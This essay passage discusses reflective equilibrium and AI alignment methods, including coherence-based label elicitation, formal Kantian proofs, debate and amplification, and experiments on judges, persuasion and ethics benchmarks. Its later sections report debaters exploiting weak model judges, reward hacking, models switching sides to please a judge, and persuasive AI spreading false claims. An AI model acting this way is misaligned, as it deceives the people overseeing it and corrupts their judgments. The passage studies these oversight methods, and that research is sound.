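The two end states differ on sentences 4 and 6, and the scores give no reason to prefer either one. A view can also be coherent from the start. Someone who begins by accepting exactly what sentence 2 implies has a total of 1, so the program changes nothing, whatever sentence 2 is about. The philosophers Kelly and McGrath imagine a person who calmly and confidently judges that morality requires killing at random. If the person's other beliefs fit this judgment, reflection may leave it in place.

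The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies from defenders of the method. T. M. Scanlon says that we needn't regard people's principles as justified just because they searched for equilibrium conscientiously. He says we should find where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better decision there. If both decisions seem equally good, we can accept that the two views are equally justified. Norman Daniels adds that background theories should have independent support. If someone adopts a theory of free will only because it supports their view of justice, the theory adds nothing to the case for that view. Rawls described the method more modestly, as a kind of psychology that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

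Scanlon's advice is sensible, but the random killer could follow it too and conclude that everyone else had decided badly. Rawls avoids the objection by no longer treating equilibrium as a test of truth. Daniels's requirement helps more, because it brings in evidence that doesn't rest on the judgments in question. If psychologists find that a judgment depends on the order of the examples, most people will agree that it is unreliable, whatever their moral theory. But such evidence can weaken a judgment without showing which one should replace it.

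### Training language models on coherence

A language model learns from many authors, so its beliefs can be inconsistent even if each author's beliefs are consistent. For example, three authors might agree that an act is wrong exactly when it is both harmful and unjustified, but disagree about a particular act.

| | Harmful? | Unjustified? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Yes | Yes | Yes |
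| Second author | Yes | No | No |
| Third author | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view contradicts the definition that all three accept. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) trained language models on texts from a simulated society of authors with known beliefs, and the models became inconsistent in this way. They then trained each model on its own output, in a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. They report that this reduced the contradictions, corrected the models' general over- or underconfidence, and eventually let them settle on a new set of beliefs. In the example, a model could become consistent by deciding that the act is wrong, that it is harmless or that it is justified, and consistency alone doesn't favour any of these.

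Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used coherence to replace human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, gives a pretrained model a set of claims and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × P − I.

P is the sum of log p(label | the claim and all the other labels), so it is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 given the others, P is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each gets 0.5, P is −2.77.

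The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradiction that a new label causes, then keeps the label if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it sometimes keeps the label, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on labels from outside.

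| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is a solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

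Human annotators got only 60 per cent right on the blog posts, so the method can bring out abilities that people lack. The third task is the closest to ethics, and its "correct" test answers were the majority votes of four people. So the model trained on its own labels was better at predicting what most people would prefer than the model trained on single annotators' labels. Coherence may have removed the annotators' scattered mistakes, as a vote does among chess players.

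Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that had learned from such labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

The method fails when the model doesn't already have the concept. The researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, and the algorithm did no better than chance at picking the poems they preferred. Without the check for contradictions, the algorithm almost always gave every pair of replies the same label, since a label is easy to predict when all the others are identical.

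*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), applied the algorithm to moral judgments. It used 2,024 examples from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' everyday moral judgments, and each of the four models matched the human labels at least 81 per cent of the time. Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what the participants thought, not a standard of what is right. The models therefore recovered people's opinions without seeing the labels, as a chess program might work out the popular move from games it had read earlier.

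### Errors that all the data share

Checking beliefs for coherence can sometimes reveal an error that everyone makes, if the error conflicts with their other beliefs. The 1100-rated players who push the pawn to b6 already know that the opponent's queen can capture on c5 and that giving away a large advantage is bad. Someone who put these beliefs together would reject the move. Similarly, a society might believe that pain matters whoever feels it, that pigs feel pain much as dogs do, and that farmers may treat pigs in ways that would be cruel to a dog. Checking these beliefs against each other would reveal the conflict even if every member held all three.

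Alizadeh and colleagues found something similar when they tested the models on 8,094 statements about whether particular groups have particular human rights. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer for 12 per cent of the statements, and coherent labelling cut this to 4.1 per cent. The models' training data presumably repeated many times that everyone has these rights, which conflicts with denying them to any one group.

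But a search for coherence tends to keep the beliefs that fit with the most others. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, which uses the same seven sentences, the person starts by accepting sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5. Sentence 2 rules out 4, so the person can't keep both. The program drops 2, because a theory based on sentence 1 accounts for the other three. If sentence 2 says that enslaved people have the same rights as everyone else, and the other three are a slaveholding society's opinions about rank and property, the program has dropped the true belief to make the false ones fit.

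*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, covers Wen and colleagues' algorithm as well as debate between models, which the next section discusses. It concludes that such methods work when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. School maths data comes mostly from correct calculation, whereas moral judgments come from people, with whatever prejudices they share.

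Coherent labels may also track the wrong property. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including a substitute for Wen and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute. One test used public statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Asked to label factual accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better. Labels based on political leaning are also coherent, and that pattern was evidently more salient to the models than accuracy.

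In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. They hoped the political claims would get intermediate scores, but the methods scored them about as confidently as the maths. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against. The researchers discovered the failure only because they had the fact-checkers' verdicts.

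### What a proof checker certifies

A proof seems to offer more than coherence, since a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, put this to use with Isabelle, a program that, like Lean, checks every step of a proof. She wrote a version of Kant's rule about universal principles in a logic of obligation and added it as an axiom. On her reading, an act is wrong if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the same principle. Her proof that lying is wrong comes down to this:

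1. I will say something false so that someone believes it.
2. If everyone says this false thing, nobody will believe it.
3. If acting on a principle would fail to achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it, acting on it is wrong.
4. If everyone acts on my principle, everyone says the false thing. (From 1)
5. So nobody believes it. (From 2 and 4)
6. So acting on my principle doesn't achieve its purpose. (From 1 and 5)
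7. So it is wrong to act on my principle. (From 3 and 6)

Isabelle certifies lines 4 to 7. Line 2 is a claim about human behaviour, which sociologists could investigate. Line 3 is Kant's rule, and a utilitarian who rejects it can accept that the proof is valid and still think some lies are right. Line 1 translates an actual lie into the terms of the logic, and the verdict can depend on the translation. Singh gives the example of a man who lies "when my name is John Doe". If only people called John Doe told this lie, others would go on believing it, so the proof wouldn't show that he was wrong to lie. Singh replies that his name isn't morally relevant, but admits that deciding what is relevant is an unsolved problem for her system.

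*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* presents a newer logic with the same difficulties. Olson (2026) proves by hand that it is wrong to borrow money on a false promise to repay it. One of his premises is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one. This is untrue as stated, because banks lend even though some borrowers cheat. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". He also notes that his logic may permit a murder if someone describes it as destroying a collection of cells. That description is true, but it leaves out what matters, and choosing a better one probably takes moral judgment.

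Formal work can still teach philosophers something. Singh used Isabelle to discover that her version of Kant's rule leads to a contradiction if it covers principles such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". She had not seen this problem in the literature. She therefore restricted the rule to principles whose circumstances don't already include the act or its purpose.

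Her program also found that Nora may lie to the man who has come to kill Ben. Korsgaard's defence of this lie depends on what the man believes about Nora. Singh entered assumptions about such beliefs, but according to a comment in the proof, the program didn't use them, because they were too weak to produce a prohibition. So the program reached Korsgaard's verdict without her reasoning. The conflict between Kant's formulas that troubled Korsgaard also couldn't arise in the program, because Singh had programmed only one of the formulas.

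Singh checked her system with eight tests, such as whether it can prohibit violence and whether obligations ever contradict each other. Her system passed all eight, while an earlier formal version of Kant's rule passed two. She took the tests from philosophical writing and moral intuition, so human judgment still decided whether the system worked.

Alan Gewirth's argument for human rights is more ambitious because he tried to begin without any moral premise. People who act for a purpose regard it as worth pursuing. They can't pursue anything without some freedom and well-being, so they must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth infers that they must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to everyone else who acts. In 2018, David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised the argument in Isabelle/HOL, the same system that Singh used. Critics have mostly attacked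 the step from needing freedom to having a right to it. A formal proof has to connect the two with some definition or premise, which critics can still reject. Using a proof checker therefore makes the disagreement easier to locate but can't resolve it.

### Why mathematicians worry less about premises

Mathematical proofs also start from premises that no checker has proved. This rarely causes trouble, because nearly all mathematicians accept the same basic axioms, and those who doubt some of them can often prove the same results from weaker ones. Mathematical terms are also easier to translate into formal language than moral ones. "Prime number" has an exact definition that covers every case, while people disagree about whether a misleading silence is a lie. Arithmetic can also be tested outside mathematics, since an engineer who used false rules of addition would soon find that the parts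 of a bridge didn't fit.

The continuum hypothesis is an exception. It is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Mathematicians who want an answer have to argue for new axioms. They ask whether an axiom seems natural, what else it implies and whether those results fit the mathematics they already trust, which is much like looking for reflective equilibrium. Most of mathematics does not depend on the answer, but in ethics the disputed premises often decide ordinary questions, such as whether a person may lie to protect a friend.

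### When agreement is evidence

If a checker can't test the premises, the fact that many people accept them may still be some evidence that they are true. How strong that evidence is depends on how those people came to agree. Suppose three methods of moral reasoning each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent, so when they agree, they are right 93 per cent of the time. But if all three took their answers from the same source, their agreement is no better evidence than a single answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time.

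In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral traditions support the same principles. The Kantian asks which principles everyone could rationally will, the rule consequentialist asks which would make things go best if everyone followed them, and the contractualist asks which nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit compared the three to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. All three can condemn a broken promise, for instance, each for a different reason.

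This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three groups of philosophers had worked separately and then compared their results. They had read one another for generations, and most had tested their theories on the same considered judgments. They would have revised a theory that allowed surgeons to cut up healthy visitors. Parfit also revised the theories himself before he compared them. The theories therefore agree partly because all three were fitted to the opinions of similar people, and under Daniels's requirement that kind of support should not be counted twice.

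Ideal-observer theories rely on the judgment of an imagined, better judge instead of actual people. David Hume and Adam Smith developed early versions, and Roderick Firth proposed a modern one in 1952. On Firth's view, an act is right if it would have the approval of someone who knew all the non-moral facts, could vividly imagine everyone's experience, and was impartial, calm and consistent. This removes many ordinary causes of error. However, nobody can consult such an observer, and two such observers might still disagree if one cared more about equality and the other about total welfare. The definition could include the correct concern, but that would settle the dispute only for people who already knew which concern was correct.

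In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a related idea, coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers from making their own moral opinions permanent, and the proposal leaves room for people to discover that they were wrong.

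Coherent extrapolated volition has nothing like the result of a game to show which of two rival extrapolations is right. Its condition that people grow up further together also makes their agreement weaker evidence, since people who have influenced one another for long enough may agree because of that influence, as members of a sect do.

Reflection alone doesn't seem to produce agreement easily. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) report in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that a computer-modelled community rarely settled on a small number of views, even when they made sure that every member reached reflective equilibrium. So when people who have reflected separately do agree, they may have recognised the same truth, or they may have started from similar judgments.

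To tell these apart, researchers can look for people or programs whose judgments have different origins. Two language models from different companies are a poor test if both learned from much the same websites. The 60 societies that Curry and colleagues studied are a better one because many had little contact with one another. Almost all the recorded judgments praised cooperation, so the approval is unlikely to come from one culture's upbringing. But if Street is right, natural selection influenced the judgments in all 60.

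## Putting a judge where the win condition was

In AlphaZero's training, the rules of the game determine who won. Some AI researchers have proposed keeping much of the method but having a person decide instead. If this worked for moral questions, a program could improve on the judgments it started with even though ethics has no win condition.

### Two copies argue and a person decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes one such proposal, called debate. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy made the most useful true points. The game is zero-sum, and both copies are trained to win it.

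AlphaZero nearly fits this description. If it recommends a move in Go, a weaker player can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy can play a reply, and the two can continue until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

Irving and colleagues hope that debate can let a judge settle questions that are far too hard for the judge to answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. She has to give a figure for each half, so she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob points out that the second figure is false. Alice has to split that range too, and Bob again picks the false part. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues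 prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

"AI safety via debate" also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. The classifier's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 4 as a 9, because the liar had used tree search to find the classifier's weak spots.

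Now suppose the question is moral. Priya promised her father before he died that she would never sell his house. Her cousin needs an operation, and selling the house would pay for it. Alice answers that Priya may sell the house, and Bob that she may not. Bob claims that a charity would pay for the operation. Alice quotes the charity's rules, which exclude the operation and which the judge can look up. Bob then argues that Priya's father left her the house only because she made the promise. Alice replies that the cousin's health matters more than a promise to someone who has died. Bob denies this, and neither copy can split the disagreement into anything easier to check.

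The result now depends on the judge's own moral opinion. The debate about primes ended in a fact that any careful judge would get right. Here, two careful judges could name different winners, and training on many such debates would teach both copies what judges tend to accept about promises. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they ask whether argument can change people's minds when their initial moral feelings are wrong.

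### A person in the place of the search

Amplification replaces AlphaGo Zero's tree search with a person who has help from copies of the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one version, in which the person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the final answer directly. This makes it a better assistant for the next question, just as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search and then improved the next search.

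For Priya's question, one round might go like this.

| Subquestion | The model's answer | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Can the cousin pay in some other way? | No | Hospital prices and her savings |
| Would the father have made an exception? | Probably | What he said and did in similar cases |
| Does a promise still bind after the person who received it has died? | Yes, but less strongly | How people answered such questions earlier in training |

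The person reads these answers and concludes that Priya may sell. Someone else could read the same three answers and conclude that the promise, though weaker, still binds her. The choice of subquestions also affects the conclusion. If nobody asks whether Priya's brother lives in the house, the answer will leave him out, and the model will learn to leave out people in his position.

Christiano and colleagues write that the person has to be involved because "there is no external objective to guide learning". The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the answers to smaller questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they ask those questions and combine the answers, and it produces most of the training examples. If all goes well, the result approximates an enormous team of copies of that person. The team could do far more work than the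 person alone, but every copy would share any prejudice the person had.

The method worked on five computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as efficiently as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and the researchers could measure success because a computer could work out the answer to each task. They note that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

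In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than amplification. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, explained that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. But when a person and a confused model discuss a promise, they may produce only a confused answer.

### How often judges pick the right side

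Researchers can measure this only for questions whose answers they know. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong about half the time.

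| | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before single adviser | Right after single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3 per cent of the time.

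Even so, 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues got higher accuracy by combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight. The combined votes were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Debate was less reliable with models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that could be due to chance. The researchers also gave models true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5 per cent of the time and wrong ones 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1 per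 cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. As with the chess players who shout out moves, a group corrects its members better when they make different mistakes.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can change the verdict. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to set the judge's first impression. The 369 judges each read one debate. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect may be smaller in general, because the researchers kept only versions that had already changed at least one model's verdict.

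Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Irving and colleagues consider offsetting such an advantage with extra points, as Go does for White, who moves second, but judges would then have to score both sides instead of just naming a winner.

Some judges in these experiments were much better than others. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, and the rest 46 per cent. In Carro and colleagues' human debates, people's most confident judgments were the most accurate. Irving and colleagues suggest finding the better judges and giving them more weight. But the decisive step in the debate about Priya involves no physical evidence, and people who are good at identifying a burglar may not be good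 at weighing promises. To find the best moral judges in the same way, researchers would need moral questions with known answers.

### Why the more persuasive side can be wrong

An AI debater trained to win the judge's verdict learns whatever persuades the judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done paid research. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. In a separate study, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

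The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but a judge in a debate gives a verdict straight away.

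An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that where extra training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also made the models less accurate. Training that rewards only persuasion does not penalize a false claim that persuades as well as a true one.

The persuader in these experiments had no opponent to correct it. An opponent can expose false claims, and the results of Rahman and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues suggest that this helps. But suppose that judges would normally choose the right side 58 per cent of the time, and that only the wrong side uses a trick worth 8.6 points. The judges would then be right about 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

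If both copies learned the trick, its effects would roughly cancel out, but the effects of a judge's prejudice would not, because only one side can appeal to it. Suppose the judges care more about people who resemble them, and the debate is about whether to help a neighbour or a greater number of strangers abroad. The copy arguing for the neighbour has an advantage that its opponent can't learn to use. More training would make this worse if it taught the copies to recognise the judges' prejudices.

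### Model judges and rubrics

Human judges are slow, so developers often use a model as the judge and train on its verdicts. Carro and colleagues (2026) summarise two recent experiments of this kind. In one, models got better at mathematics by debating in front of a weaker model judge, but they also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's verdicts. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

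*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on moral questions. The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which four models each gave a stable opinion when the wording changed. The models then debated one another in every pairing and argued both sides of each question, while a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts per question.

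The judge chose the same side of a question 84.5 per cent of the time, regardless of which model argued for it. The researchers suspect it was largely following its prior opinions. But one side may often have had the better case, since some of the dilemmas were meant to be easy. With the detective stories, Liu and colleagues could have checked by comparing the verdicts with the solutions. The dilemmas had no answer key, so the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy.

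The debaters also adapted to the judge. In some debates, a model read a description of the judge before choosing its side. In one case, the model's own opinion was that duty mattered more than revenge, but the judge was described as vindictive and in favour of vigilante justice. In such conflicts, models often chose the side the judge would like. Without a description, they rarely abandoned their own opinion.

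The researchers then asked a second model, GPT-5-chat, to compare the arguments on relevance, clarity, use of evidence and strategy. It rated the models' arguments as clearer and more relevant when they argued against their own opinion, but the models won more debates when they argued for it. Training on debate results would therefore reward different arguments from training on clarity and relevance, and the experiment does not show which arguments were closer to the truth.

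A written rubric makes a judge's standards explicit. For Priya's case, it might give two points for discussing the promise, two for discussing the cousin's health, one for considering other relatives and one for a clear recommendation. A model judge checks each item, and the total is the reward. An answer can score all six points whether it concludes that Priya may sell or that she may not. *MoReBench*, by Chiu and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to 1,000 moral scenarios, with more than 23,000 criteria that experts consider important for reasoning about them. It is a test of models, but developers could use criteria like these as a reward.

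Training on a rubric could teach a model to notice what careful people notice, which would be an improvement on copying hasty judgments. But an answer earns no credit for raising something the rubric's writers missed. If they never thought of the tenants in the house, an answer that discusses the tenants scores no higher than one that ignores them.

### Recognising a better moral adviser

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

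As the title indicates, these ratings measure perceived expertise. Readers may prefer advice because it is right, because it is considerate, or because it agrees with what they already thought. If researchers asked 1100-rated chess players to choose between the pawn move to b6 and the capture on a6, many would prefer b6, and an adviser who recommended it would get good ratings. The ratings are useful to a company that wants to know whether customers will trust its model, but they can't show that the model is a better moral judge than its readers, because readers might reject its best advice.

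The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that society should eventually let AI systems make most of its important decisions. The author thinks the systems should first show that they can do philosophy well. They should sometimes hold moral views that people don't, and professional philosophers could say whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But Bentham's Bulldog also expects that people might not believe an AI whose moral answers differed from their own. Philosophers might not believe it either. They can recognise a clever objection or a hidden assumption without liking the conclusion, but if they disagree with the AI about a basic premise, they may attribute its view to a mistake.

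The same essay suggests trying the systems on decisions with lower stakes, such as running a company. This would test whether they can plan and keep promises, but the company's profits would not show whether it should have paid its cleaners more.

### The argument against ethics benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in the journal AI and Ethics (2025) that no benchmark can show whether an AI system is ethical. They begin with moral dilemmas, which researchers have often used as benchmarks. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian would act in both cases, a Kantian would at least refuse to push, and most people say they would divert the trolley but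 not push.

Philosophers use such cases to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. Anyone who marks one answer as correct in a benchmark has already taken a side in the conflict the benchmark was supposed to settle. LaCroix and Luccioni add that talk of correct answers assumes moral realism, and that AI researchers are not usually entitled to this assumption. They also argue that even if they are wrong about the nature of ethics, real-world situations vary too much for such a benchmark to be possible. They recommend asking about values instead and stating whose values a system is supposed to follow.

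This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof that a system is ethical. It has less force against more modest tests. Utilitarians and Kantians both condemn torturing a child for fun, so a system that approved of it would fail by either standard. Researchers can also test whether a system follows values they have stated openly, as LaCroix and Luccioni's own recommendation seems to allow. Someone unsure whether moral realism is true can still use both kinds of test.

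But modest tests can't identify a system that is morally better than people. A decent system and a far wiser one would both condemn the torture and get full marks. Similarly, a chess test that only checked whether players left their queen open to capture might give a good club player and AlphaZero the same score. To separate them, the test would need harder positions, and in ethics the harder questions have no agreed answers.

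Elo ratings can separate the club player from AlphaZero without anyone understanding how either plays. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can tell from the result which is probably better. Carro and colleagues' 2025 paper also gives its debaters Elo ratings. OpenAI's o3 came top with 110.7, and two of the other three models were below zero. Changing the arbiter of a chess game wouldn't change who was checkmated, but a model won one of these debates when the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred its side of the question, so a different judge could have reversed the ranking.
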